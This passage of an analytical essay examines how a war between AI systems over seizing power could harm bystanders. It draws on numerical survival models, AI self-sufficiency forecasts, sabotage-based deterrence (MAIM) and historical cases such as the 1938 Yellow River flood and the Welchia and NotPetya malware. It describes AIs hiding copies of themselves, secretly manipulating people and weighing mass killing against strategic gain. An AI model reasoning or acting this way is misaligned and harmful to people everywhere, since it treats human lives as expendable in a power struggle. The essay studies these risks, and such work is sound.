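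The same device worked differently in Mexico. Ford installed it in certain new models in some states and advertised which ones had it, so thieves could avoid them. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, explains this with a model in which a thief compares the payment for a stolen car with the risk of getting caught. If any car might have a tracker, the risk rises for all of them, but if thieves know that only some models have one, they can switch to the others. In the published version, *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, the theft risk for protected cars fell by 48 per cent, but thefts of the same models rose in states without the service, offsetting 18 per cent of the reduction.

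An AI's visible defences could divert attacks in a similar way. If a rival sees that the defender's data centres have thick walls and their own reactors, it may instead attack the public grid that supplies the defender's chip factories. The diversion in Mexico was only partial, and it might be smaller in a war, since the rival gains nothing from attacking people whose losses don't hurt the defender. People would be at greatest risk if they lived near something that the defender needed but hadn't protected.

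Hidden defences could help everyone if they worked like Lojack, the hidden tracker for stolen cars. Suppose the defender places secret alarms in some copies of a program that millions of organisations use, and any of these alarms might reveal where the rival is. The rival couldn't tell which copies had alarms, so it would have to be careful about breaking into any hospital or bank that used the program. People would be safer even though the defender wasn't trying to protect them.

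If the defender hid copies of itself in those hospitals and banks, secrecy would endanger people instead of protecting them. A car thief who isn't sure which cars have trackers may steal fewer cars, because a tracker is a trap. But the hidden copies would be the attacker's target, so an AI that isn't sure which computers contain them may destroy more computers, including some that contain no copies.

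Protection that is cheap for society can be missing because the party that would have to provide it gets too little of the benefit. Suppose that making a power grid harder to attack costs 10 and brings benefits worth 100, of which the defender receives 8. A defender indifferent to the benefits others receive won't do it, because it would lose 2.

The law may also limit protection. otto.barten and Martin point out that an AI security company might have few rights to act outside its clients' computers, and that an AI police force could act only within its own country and after a crime had begun. These limits would apply mainly to law-abiding defenders. An indifferent AI might ignore them, but it would also have no duty to the public, whom the limits exist to protect.

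### An example of survival with and without a defender

Even an AI that wins most of its wars may leave people slightly worse off than if it had never fought. Suppose an indifferent defender beats its rival 90 per cent of the time. People survive 30 per cent of its victories and 10 per cent of its defeats. Their overall chance of survival is

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28

or 28 per cent. A second defender cares about people and avoids the most destructive methods, so it wins only 60 per cent of the time. People survive 90 per cent of its victories and, again, 10 per cent of its defeats. Their chance is

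0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

or 58 per cent, about twice as high, although this defender loses four times as often.

Now suppose that people would survive an uncontested takeover 30 per cent of the time. The indifferent defender has then lowered their chance of survival by two percentage points. Their chance is higher after an uncontested takeover than after the defender's defeat (10 per cent) because a rival that has to fight for power does more damage, and because an AI that faces no opponent gives up very little by sparing people.

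All these numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which ones matter:

| Indifferent defender | People survive |
|---|---|
| As described | 28% |
| Wins every time | 30% |
| People survive 30% of its defeats instead of 10% | 30% |
| People survive 60% of its victories instead of 30% | 55% |

Even if the defender were certain to win, people would be only as likely to survive as after an uncontested takeover. Making its victories less deadly helps much more, because each additional percentage point of survival after a victory adds 0.9 points to people's overall chance of survival, while each additional point in the defender's chance of winning adds 0.2. A defender whose protection people share is therefore usually a better choice for them than a stronger but indifferent one.

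The caring defender's chance of winning matters more, since people do so much better when it wins. But it would have to win only 22.5 per cent of the time to give people the same chance of survival as the indifferent one, and 25 per cent to match an uncontested takeover. Legal and moral limits could therefore weaken it a lot before it lost its advantage. Staying within the law could also help it, as otto.barten and Martin note, by giving it access to money, public trust and official help that its opponent lacked. If caring about people made no difference to its methods, and people survived only 40 per cent of its victories, their overall chance of survival would be 28 per cent, the same as with the indifferent defender.

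Whether the indifferent defender is better for people than no defender depends mostly on how deadly an uncontested takeover would be. If only 10 per cent of people would survive one, the defender raises their chance of survival by 18 percentage points. If about half would survive, as Greenblatt estimates, it lowers their chance by 22 points, while the caring defender still raises it by 8. Nobody knows the true figure, and reasonable guesses fall both above and below 28 per cent, the chance of survival with the indifferent defender.

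The example also assumes that the war takes place. A defender might be so hard to beat that its rival never tries to seize power. Suppose people had a 95 per cent chance of surviving the resulting peace. If their chance of surviving a takeover is 30 per cent, the indifferent defender makes them safer as long as it has more than about a 3 per cent chance of deterring its rival. If their chance of surviving a takeover is 50 per cent, the defender needs more than about a 33 per cent chance. People would also have to keep their food, land and electricity, which they might not if the two AIs agreed to divide the world between them.

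## What could make an indifferent AI limit the damage?

An AI that gives human life no weight may still have practical reasons to spare people. It may need their labour, want their factories or benefit from their help. These reasons reduce what the AI gains from a destructive war, and they don't depend on any agreement between the fighters.

In the earlier example, the defender chose a strike that killed four billion people because its payoff was 89, compared with 85 for an attack on the rival's machines alone. Suppose those deaths also lowered the value of everything the winner gained, because too few people were left to run it. If the value fell by a little over 4 per cent, the defender would do better with the targeted attack. In the harder version, where the targeted attack wins only half the time, the value would have to fall by about 41 per cent. So the need for people to run things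 may restrain a defender only when it is confident that a targeted attack would win.

### While machines depend on people

If people disappeared today, AI systems would soon stop running, so an AI that killed everyone would destroy itself too. This would remain true until there was a self-sufficient AI population, which Ajeya Cotra of the AI research organisation METR describes as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Its robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, build data centres and repair power stations.

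In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when this dependence might end. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need the work of tens of millions of people, and thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee, who has long covered robotics, gives that less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

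Chip production is especially concentrated. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, although its US expansion began operating in 2025. TSMC's share of the market for making chips that other companies design reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The factories depend on ASML, the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, according to RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders*.

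Two AI systems at war would probably both need these chip factories, and neither could quickly build its own, so each would have a reason to leave the factories and their staff alone. But an AI needs electricity constantly, while it can go without new chips until its old ones fail. In a war lasting weeks, it would have a much stronger reason to spare power station workers than chip engineers. An AI with a large stock of processors might even destroy the factories, endangering the engineers, because a rival without such a stock would need them more.

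Robots are still far from replacing these workers. UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, admits that its latest humanoid robots are only 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, according to Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. They move parts, stack boxes and check for defects, and a person has to change the robots' hands between tasks. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that robots in a car-parts factory take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps to learn to hold the parts steadily. According to the same article, harder car-making jobs, such as welding and wiring, are expected to remain beyond humanoid robots for at least eight more years.

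The number of robots is growing quickly, though. City News Service expects Chinese shipments to rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026. If they kept growing at that rate, they would pass 40 million a year in 2032, but few products grow that fast for so long. Lee doubts that numbers are the main problem. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week needs constant repair, while a human body can work for decades. Cotra thinks the robots' main weakness is their intelligence, which she expects to improve quickly.

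They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, it could take everyone else decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know which settings prevent which problems. Cotra replies that companies will profit from training AI systems on that knowledge, and that a capable enough AI could recover much of it by trial and error.

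To expand, an AI also needs builders. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that each megawatt of new data centre capacity takes about five person-years of labour, and each megawatt of generating capacity about six. A one-gigawatt data centre with its own power station would take about 11,000 person-years to build.

AIs' dependence on people is likely to fade gradually. Cotra distinguishes three milestones for any industry in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. At adequacy, machines can just about keep producing something without people. At parity, losing the AIs would hurt production more than losing the people. At supremacy, production would rise if the people were gone, because managing and feeding them would take more than they contributed. In the example, people might still be worth the 4 per cent needed to restrain a confident defender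 until shortly before supremacy. Their value would fall below the 41 per cent needed to restrain a desperate one much sooner.

Most people could lose this protection even before robots are good enough to replace them. Lee and Cotra discuss a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with this, but he thinks it could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. Suppose such an AI needed 40 million workers, about one person in 200, and could instruct anyone. A war that killed five billion people would still leave it with far more workers than it needed, and it wouldn't matter much which people survived. By contrast, an AI that relies on particular engineers in Taiwan has to keep them alive, along with whoever feeds and supplies them.

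The location of the work would widen the protection somewhat. Lee points out that the remaining human jobs would be scattered around the world, so somebody would have to be at a particular mine in Chile, for instance, when the machines there needed help. Workers also need food, water and tolerable weather wherever they are, which gives the AI a reason to preserve some farmland and avoid the worst changes to the climate. But it could feed 40 million people with a tiny fraction of the world's present harvest.

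### What the winner would want intact

A winner could use its rival's factories, power stations and computers, so it has a reason not to destroy them. They would also be hard to replace. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, written by someone who spent more than three years introducing AI into chip factories, estimates that even if humanoid robots became available tomorrow, chip production would grow by only 8.4 to 9.1 per cent a year over the next few years, up from 7 per cent. If that is right, an AI that destroyed the existing chip factories in an early war would wait a long time for new ones.

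For now, a factory is worth little without the people who know how to run it, so an AI trying to capture one also needs its staff. Once machines can do the work, the AI could prefer the factory empty. A pathogen or a cut in the water supply would kill the workers and leave the equipment in good condition, whereas a missile would damage the equipment too. An AI that wants to capture machinery therefore has a reason to avoid explosions and electromagnetic pulses, but it could find methods that kill only people more attractive.

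Much of the present economy would also be useless to such a winner. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* models an economy that grows as fast as possible and leaves out consumer goods, because they don't help to produce anything else. Even mines and factories have some inputs that are only for the workers, such as lunches, offices and vehicles with drivers' cabs. An AI without human workers could do without all of these, as well as homes, hospitals and most farms. It would still want ports, power lines and steelworks, and people who used the same ones would benefit for as long as the AI let them.

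Fast growth makes captured factories less valuable. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects robots to take over more physical work until they can do all of it, including making more robots, and argues that fully automated industry could double about once a year with current physical technology. At that rate, a winner that captured an industry as large as its own would double its capacity and save a year of building. If half of the captured industry were in ruins, it would still save about seven months, so the destruction would set the winner back only five months. If industry doubled every month, the setback would be less than two weeks.

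An AI that planned over billions of years would lose little by having to rebuild industry after a conflict, since each year of delay would reduce what it could eventually reach by only about one part in five billion. It would destroy all of a rival's industry for even a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of winning, as long as it kept enough machines of its own to start growing again. Captured industry matters far more to an AI that has short-term goals or expects to fight a third AI soon afterwards.

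### Help from people, and the threat to withdraw it

People could choose whether to help one AI against another by repairing its power lines, reporting where its rival's copies were running, or letting it use government computers. Suppose this help adds six percentage points to the defender's chance of winning, and people would withdraw it if the defender used the environmental strike. The strike's payoff would then fall from 89 to 83, making the targeted attack, at 85, the better choice. In the harder version, the help would have to add more than 37 points to change the defender's choice.

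Allies can set conditions in return for their help, which may give them an advantage over people whom the AI needs only for their labour. They could ask the defending AI to keep the water running in cities where it has no workers, or to stop building before waste heat ruins the harvest. If their help was valuable enough, they could protect people, infrastructure and the biosphere.

The threat to withdraw help works only under three conditions. People have to know which AI caused the damage, and the officials in the Robot Insurgency exercise struggled to identify even a single attacker. Enough people have to act together, although some may side with the rival and others may keep working out of fear. The defender also has to need their help after the strike, and it will not if the strike wins the war in a day.

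Cotra notes that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough, and refusal by almost everyone else on Earth would have little effect. She adds that AI systems might manipulate people into building what they need, perhaps in secret, so some people might help an AI without knowing it.

Taking sides is also dangerous for the people who help. A technician who keeps the defending AI's power station running makes that AI harder to defeat, so an attacker that would have ignored the technician's town may now have a reason to attack it.

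### Hostages and human shields

A rival has no reason to take hostages if the defender is indifferent to people, but it may if the defender cares about them. Suppose a rival threatens a city of ten million people unless the defender hands over a data centre. If the defender values the data centre at 3 and the city's population at 5, it would be better off giving in. It would be open to such blackmail unless others believed that it never gave in.

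The same indifference means that having people nearby wouldn't protect a target. If two data centres are equally important and equally easy to hit, an indifferent attacker has no reason to prefer the one in the desert to the one beneath a hospital. A human government would probably hesitate to bomb the hospital. An AI that fears both a government and a rival AI therefore has a reason to put its machines in cities. This might protect the machines from the government, but it would put residents in danger if the rival attacked.

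If the defender needs certain people, a rival could use them as hostages, for example by threatening the engineers at the defender's chip factory. While the defender relies on human workers, it has a reason to protect them and its rival has a reason to threaten them. Once robots do the work, both reasons disappear, and the workers are in danger only from attacks aimed at something else.

### Deterrence by sabotage

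*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that governments deter one another from seizing power through AI by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A country that raced to build superintelligence would frighten its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore disable the project, and a country that expected this would be less likely to start.

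Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalating series of attacks. Spies first learn what a project is doing. Insiders or hackers then quietly damage the AI's training, for example by tampering with its data. If that fails, overt cyberattacks could disable a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next step is physical attacks on data centres and their power plants, which they consider probably unnecessary. The last is wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

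They think data centres are too vulnerable for a country to ignore such threats. No country can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in.

Several of their recommendations are meant to limit the damage. Governments should agree on what each level of attack means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. Governments should also get better at disabling AI projects with software, so that they don't have to use missiles. Inspections could show which data centres run only ordinary consumer services, so that an attacker could leave those alone. Countries should build large AI data centres in remote areas, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos.

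Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the research institute IAPS, examines whether this deterrence would work. For simplicity, it assumes that the United States leads in AI and that China threatens the sabotage. Deterrence then requires that China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, that China is willing to attack, and that the United States backs down. Delaney puts the probabilities at roughly 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming the previous conditions hold. Multiplying them gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months.

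Fear of escalation is perhaps the most serious objection he considers. China might reasonably expect fierce retaliation for a strike on American soil, especially if the United States had promised it. China might also expect to catch up quickly by copying American advances, or doubt that even a superintelligence could overcome its nuclear weapons. Either belief would give it less reason to attack.

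He also considers the objection that no clear line separates acceptable AI projects from unacceptable ones. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a country could enlarge its training runs gradually and never give its opponents an obvious moment to act. Delaney replies that uncertainty can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, and is probably more careful as a result. An attacker could also start with minor sabotage to show what it won't tolerate.

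The sabotage might fail if the leading country moved its computers underground or spread training over many sites. Delaney replies that AI computing is currently very centralised and that moving it would take so much time and money that others could catch up. He also mentions nuclear explosions high above the country as a way to set AI back by years. Vermeer was much more doubtful that the electromagnetic pulse from such explosions would reach shielded data centres, and people would lose their electricity either way.

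All of this concerns governments, and only part of it applies to a war between autonomous AI systems. A threat of sabotage might deter an AI that values its processors. But sabotage works best against a large project in a known place, not against a rogue AI with copies on thousands of ordinary computers.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also say that MAIM works only if dangerous AI remains in the hands of rational actors. An indifferent AI could be rational and still have no cities of its own to protect from retaliation. MAIM might still help people by delaying such systems, since it's meant to work before anyone has built a superintelligence.

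### Making restraint cheaper

People may be able to change which method an indifferent AI prefers, or make its preferred method less deadly. Building data centres in remote places does the second. Suppose a missile attack on a data centre would kill 20,000 people if the centre were in a city and 200 if it were in a desert. If the attack worked equally well in both places, moving the data centre to the desert would prevent 99 per cent of the deaths, even if the attacker did not care about them.

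Building a data centre far from people doesn't fully protect them if it shares its electricity with a city. Delaney recommends keeping data centres separate from critical civilian and military infrastructure as well as far from people. If the fund's system and the water pumps in the opening story had been on separate power lines, the attack could have stopped the system and left the pumps running. But an AI with its own electricity has less reason to defend the public grid. Separation would still be worthwhile if attacks on AI systems were the main danger to the grid, but less clearly so if the grid itself was also a target.

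Chip factories are harder to move. They need thousands of skilled workers, who need homes, schools and hospitals nearby.

People could also make targeted attacks more likely to succeed. In the example, the environmental strike was worth 89. If better information about the rival's machines raised the targeted attack's chance of winning from 90 to 95 per cent, that attack would be worth 90 and the defender would choose it. In the harder version, the chance would have to rise from 50 to more than 87 per cent. Inspections and records of where AI chips are could provide some of this information, though an AI that ran on stolen or hidden computers wouldn't appear in the records. The same information could also make an AI more likely to strike first, because it would have a better chance of hitting all of its rival's machines at once.

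Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM to work avoid the very highest level of cybersecurity at AI projects, so that countries can watch each other and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. For those who would rather win the race, he suggests stronger buildings and training spread over many sites. Spreading the computers out could be worse for bystanders, because an attacker would have to hit more places, some of which would be close to people.

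Governments could also keep people necessary for longer by requiring human staff at power stations and chip factories and banning machines that run without them. Forethought accepts that people may choose not to automate all physical work, but expects economic incentives to push towards full automation. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready. And such a rule would protect people only if the AI couldn't manage without them. If robots could take over the work within a week, an AI planning a war could count that week's disruption among its losses.

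## What do past wars and automated defences show?

There has been no war between AI systems to study. The closest substitutes are wars in which an army harmed civilians while defending its own side, and computer programs that people released to fight other programs. The best-known cases show what defenders chose when sparing bystanders seemed to make defence harder. They can't show how often defenders harm bystanders, because people remember these cases for the harm done.

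### The Yellow River in 1938

In June 1938, Japanese troops were advancing west along a railway in central China. If they took the junction at Zhengzhou, they could turn south towards Wuhan, where China's Nationalist government had moved after losing its capital, Nanjing. The Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, had his troops break the Yellow River's dikes so that the water would cut the railway before the Japanese reached Zhengzhou. According to the historian Micah Muscolino, in *Yellow River flood, 1938-47*, Wuhan would otherwise have fallen within days, and China would probably have had to surrender.

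Soldiers opened the dike at Huayuankou on 9 June after two failed attempts, when the Japanese were less than 50 kilometres away. The government gave very little public warning, because the Japanese might have heard it and advanced faster, and only people living close to the breach got any notice. The flood spread at about 16 kilometres a day, so a wider warning could have given people farther away several days to leave, although many farmers didn't want to abandon wheat that was ready to harvest.

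The water stopped Japan's advance on Zhengzhou. Japan attacked along the Yangzi River instead and took Wuhan in October, but by then the Chinese government had withdrawn into the interior. The China Project's *Breaching the Yellow River and the horrors of war* (2023) suggests the breach may have been militarily justified, since the delay let the Nationalists keep fighting. Dutch, in *The Largest Act of Environmental Warfare in History*, rates it only a marginal success. The breach stayed open until March 1947, more than eight years after Wuhan fell.

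A post-war investigation put the death toll at 893,303, or 4.6 per cent of the population in the affected areas, and the number of people displaced at 3.9 million. Other published death tolls are nearer half a million. The website Hidabroot gives 30,000 to 80,000, but only for people who drowned in the initial flooding. Much of the disagreement comes from which deaths each figure includes. Muscolino finds that hunger and illness killed far more people than drowning did, and those deaths continued for years. A famine also struck Henan province in 1942, and nobody can say exactly how many of its victims would have lived if the river had stayed in its old course.

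The war made accurate counting impossible, and both governments used the flood for propaganda. A week after the breach, a Japanese report claimed that 150,000 people had drowned. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, later reports rejected the early death tolls because the water was generally shallow and most people could escape it. The Nationalists blamed Japanese bombing for the flood and, according to Wikipedia's *1938 Yellow River flood*, claimed that 12 million peasants lived on the flooded land, about twice as many as later estimates. The post-war total is more careful than these claims, but it is still an estimate, even though it is given as an exact six-digit number.

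Much of the harm came after the emergency had passed. Each army built dikes to push the river towards the other, while silt raised the riverbed and made new floods more likely. The dikes broke dozens of times between 1938 and 1945, and the flooded area grew. In 1943, the Nationalists repaired some of the dikes, partly to keep the river in place as a barrier against the Japanese. An AI that wrecked a region to stop its rival might likewise benefit from the damage and have no reason to repair it.

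The comparison has limits. Chiang's government was defending a country that included the flood's victims, and the Japanese army had already committed atrocities against Chinese civilians, so people in the river's path would not have been safe without the flood. An indifferent AI that defends only itself would not be protecting the people it harms. But the Nationalist leaders knew the flood would do great damage and accepted it, because they thought restraint could lose them the war.

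### French railways in 1944

The Allied landing in Normandy depended on keeping German reinforcements away. Solly Zuckerman, a British zoologist advising the Allied command, proposed bombing 79 rail centres in France and Belgium, especially their repair yards. Carl Spaatz, the head of the American bomber force, wanted to attack German oil supplies instead, and Arthur Harris, his British counterpart, wanted to keep bombing German cities. Other officers preferred smaller raids in France closer to the landing.

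*How Many Frenchmen Did You Kill?* (Dodd and Knapp, 2008) describes the argument that followed. Officials warned Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, to expect between 80,000 and 160,000 civilian casualties, a quarter of whom would die. Churchill proposed a ceiling of 10,000 deaths. Arthur Tedder, the deputy commander of the invasion, agreed to attack only places where he expected no more than 100 people to die, and he sent Churchill running totals. *Bombing France* (Foucrier, 2020) gives a higher final toll than Dodd and Knapp.

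| Estimate or count | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| Forecast before the debate | 20,000–40,000 |
| Churchill's ceiling | 10,000 |
| Tedder's report of 23 May, from Axis figures | 6,062 |
| Axis figures a week later | 10,776 |
| Total in Dodd and Knapp | just under 11,000 |
| Total in Foucrier | 12,000–15,000 |

The lower total excludes targets in the far south, which may explain much of the gap. One raid on Marseille on 27 May killed 1,752 people, more than seventeen times the limit for one place. Tedder suspected that the Axis figures were too high, and by July his own estimate had fallen below 10,000.

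The toll was well below the forecast, but this doesn't prove that the ceiling saved thousands of lives. The forecast had overstated the weight of bombs the plan would need, and Zuckerman's corrected forecast was only 8,000 to 16,000 victims. The bombing also went ahead while ministers argued, and by 26 April bombers had hit 32 of the 79 targets. Churchill finally appealed to President Roosevelt, who refused to restrict the commanders in ways that might endanger the landing or Allied soldiers' lives.

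The military benefit is also uncertain. French rail traffic had halved by early June, and Air University's *The Transportation Plan* credits the bombing with making daylight movement almost impossible across most of France, Belgium and the Netherlands. Foucrier thinks the plan made less difference than this suggests. Four years of occupation had already run down the railways, the Germans moved some supplies by boat on the Seine, and Hitler held his best units near Calais because he thought Normandy was a diversion. If Foucrier is right, the Allies killed more than 10,000 people for a smaller gain than they expected. A fighter chooses its methods by the gain it expects, so it can kill bystanders in attacks that turn out to bring no advantage.

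Churchill's concern for the French was partly political. He feared a lasting breach with France, and Anthony Eden, his foreign secretary, wanted to keep the help of French railway workers, who were sabotaging trains. Neither worry applied in Germany, where British orders from 1941 onwards made breaking civilian morale an essential aim. The same air force and aircraft were therefore used with much more care for French lives than for German ones.

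Even in France, Britain abandoned this care when the danger to itself grew. In October 1942, British rules forbade attacks on occupied territory if there was any doubt about accuracy and a large error might seriously damage a populated area. Less than three months later, after merchant ship losses had nearly doubled in a year, the War Cabinet approved the bombing of whole towns around the German submarine bases on the French coast. The raids wrecked Lorient but left its concrete submarine shelters intact.

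Control weakened again after the Normandy landing, when commanders decided on raids that would earlier have needed the cabinet's approval. In July, bombing killed some 2,000 people in Caen and left craters that slowed the British advance. In September, raids on Le Havre killed more than 1,500 people but had little effect on the German defences. Churchill had feared that French opinion would turn against the Allies, but it had not, so one of the main reasons for restraint had gone. Allied bombing killed perhaps 60,000 French civilians over the whole war, at least four times as many as the railway plan did.

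An AI might aim far better than the bomber crews of 1944, who often missed. But an AI indifferent to human deaths would have no reason to limit them once it no longer needed human help.

### When governments attack civilians on purpose

The bombers over France aimed at railways, ports and soldiers, whereas British policy in Germany made civilians themselves a target. Deliberate targeting is not collateral damage, but it is still evidence about restraint, because a government that turns to it gives up a limit it had legal and moral reasons to keep.

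*Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, by the political scientist Alexander Downes, examines when governments target civilians, using wars between states from 1816 to 2003. *Tallying Collateral Damage*, a 2009 post about his data on the blog Duck of Minerva, describes a set of 100 wars, the earliest from 1823. For each party to a war, the data include low, medium and high estimates of civilian deaths, and a separate yes-or-no measure of whether there is evidence that its government targeted civilians directly.

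Downes tested several possible explanations together, and the results supported the two already mentioned, desperation in wars of attrition and the wish to annex territory. His main example of desperation is Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, which was meant to starve the country into surrender. A government that wants territory may attack civilians even when it is not desperate, because it sees the people living there as a threat to its army and a source of later rebellion.

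Democracies have not reliably spared foreign civilians in war. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes finds that democracies are especially likely to target civilians when desperate. His *Restraint or Propellant?* (2007) reports that in wars of attrition, democracies kill about as many civilians as autocracies do, and perhaps more, plausibly because elected leaders answer to voters for their own soldiers' deaths. An AI that cared only about its owner's country might likewise kill many foreigners to save a few of its people.

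The statistics have weaknesses. A long war gives a government more time to start attacking civilians, so wars of attrition could be more likely to include such attacks even if desperation in any given month had little effect. The death estimates are also rough. The Wilson Quarterly's *Victims of War*, a review of Downes's book, says that nobody knows the civilian losses of the First World War even to the nearest million.

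It is also unclear how often attacks on civilians work. Cochran (2010) describes research in which terrorists who target civilians rarely achieve their goals, and other research in which fighters target civilians because they believe it will help. That belief is enough to cause attacks even if it is wrong. If such attacks really are ineffective, an AI that judged them more accurately might use them less often than governments have.

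The pattern in wars of attrition resembles the earlier case of an AI defender whose targeted attack wins only half the time. The pattern in wars of conquest is closer to the case of an AI that wants land for power stations and expects the people living there to sabotage them. Neither pattern shows how large the effect would be for a fighter with no scruples to begin with.

### Software that fought other software

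In August 2003, a self-copying program, or worm, called Blaster spread between computers through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had published a repair the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. About a week after Blaster appeared, someone released a second worm, Welchia. *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (Naraine, 2003) describes how Welchia deleted Blaster from any computer it entered, then downloaded and installed Microsoft's repair and restarted the machine. Welchia was a small, crude version of the neutralising machine that LeCun proposed.

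Each copy of Welchia sent out test messages to find other computers, and together these messages did the damage by swamping whole networks. Welchia could also enter through a second flaw, so a computer patched against Blaster might still catch it.

The US Navy had kept the Blaster worm out with antivirus software and was about to install Microsoft's patch when Welchia, a worm designed to remove Blaster, infected its network. Welchia nearly halted web services on 50,000 Navy computers, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had also coped well with Blaster but then struggled with Welchia. For both, Welchia did more harm than Blaster. The technology company blog Smarter MSP writes that Welchia also forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand.

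Accounts of the damage differ. Smarter MSP writes that the worm shut down the Navy's unclassified network, but IT World Canada reported that the Navy denied the network ever went offline. A federal official said afterwards that the two weeks of attacks had caused no significant damage. The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver (2003) nevertheless wrote on a security mailing list that the Navy's trouble should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

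Nobody has established who wrote Welchia, so its purpose can only be inferred from its code. The author may have wanted to help. A slower search would probably have spared the networks, though it would have given Blaster more time to spread. The author did limit the damage by setting the worm to delete itself on 1 January 2004.

In late 2016, criminals used Mirai, a network of hijacked household devices such as cameras and routers, to flood websites and internet companies with traffic. A person or group calling itself The Janit0r responded with BrickerBot, malware that broke into insecure devices and deliberately ruined them by overwriting the software they needed to run. This stopped the devices from joining Mirai but also left their owners unable to use them.

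The Janit0r claimed to have begun in November 2016. *Brickerbot botnet, the thingbot that permanently destroys IoT devices* (Paganini, 2017) dates the first detection by security researchers to 20 March 2017. By The Janit0r's own count, BrickerBot had destroyed more than 2 million devices by April 2017 (Slashdot, *Developer of BrickerBot Malware Claims He Destroyed Over Two Million Devices*) and more than 10 million by December 2017 (BGD e-GOV CIRT, *BrickerBot Author Retires Claiming to Have Bricked over 10 Million IoTs*). The Janit0r also claimed that BrickerBot had 84 routines for securing devices and destroyed only those too badly designed to protect.

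It is hard to tell whether this helped. In *BrickerBot*, the security company F5 reports a lull in attacks on such devices. It suspects that BrickerBot or a similar program may have caused the lull, but lacks the data to be sure. Even 10 million devices would have been only about one in 840 of those in use in 2017, and some owners probably bought replacements that were just as insecure.

Meanwhile, bystanders lost internet access. Loeb (2017) connects BrickerBot with an attack on modems at the Indian telecoms company BSNL that disconnected thousands of customers. When a large number of Deutsche Telekom's customers lost service in November 2016, observers thought criminals were trying to expand the Mirai botnet. The Janit0r later claimed BrickerBot had been disabling the routers to keep Mirai out. If this is true, observers mistook the defence for the attack it was meant to stop, as officials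 might in a war between AI systems.

Mirai ran on cheap cameras and routers, so The Janit0r destroyed those devices. Using the same method against an AI running in hospitals and banks would do far more harm.

### NotPetya

The NotPetya cyberattack shows how far damage can spread beyond an attack's intended target. It struck on 27 June 2017 through an update to tax software that many Ukrainian businesses used, and encrypted the hard drives of the computers it reached, according to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*. The British and American governments blamed Russia in February 2018. The White House called the attack reckless (Insurance Journal, 2018).

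The malware soon reached international companies. It disrupted the systems for loading and unloading ships at 76 ports run by the Danish shipping company Maersk, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*. It also stopped production at the drug maker Merck, which had to borrow vaccine from the US emergency stockpile.

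Estimates of the losses vary widely. Companies had reported about $1.2 billion by the end of 2017, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review*, which expected the real figure to be much higher. A later list on Zinio, a digital newsstand, has larger losses for six companies outside Ukraine:

| Company | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| Merck | $870 million |
| FedEx | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain | $384 million |
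| Maersk | $300 million |
| Mondelēz | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $129 million |

These add up to almost $2.3 billion. The same list gives a White House estimate of $10 billion for the total.

CCDCOE reports that 80 per cent of the affected computer systems were in Ukraine, though some of the most expensive failures were elsewhere. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. That is less plausible if damage means money, because it would leave only $2 billion of the $10 billion for the rest of the world, less than those six companies lost.

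Nobody outside the operation knows whether NotPetya's planners misjudged how far the malware would spread or knew and didn't care. The victims abroad would have suffered the same losses either way. Most of those losses were financial and fell on large companies that could survive them, so NotPetya is better evidence of how damage spreads than of how many people a larger attack would kill.

### Reasons to care about the victims

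In most of these cases, the people who started the damage could not stop it when they wanted to. Chiang's engineers could not steer the river reliably, and Welchia's author could not recall the copies filling the Navy's network. Precautions also tended to conflict with winning. Chiang's government withheld warnings to avoid alerting the Japanese, and British ministers refused to tell French coastal towns exactly when to expect bombers because the Germans could have used the information against the aircrews. An AI planning a surprise attack would have the same reason to withhold warnings.

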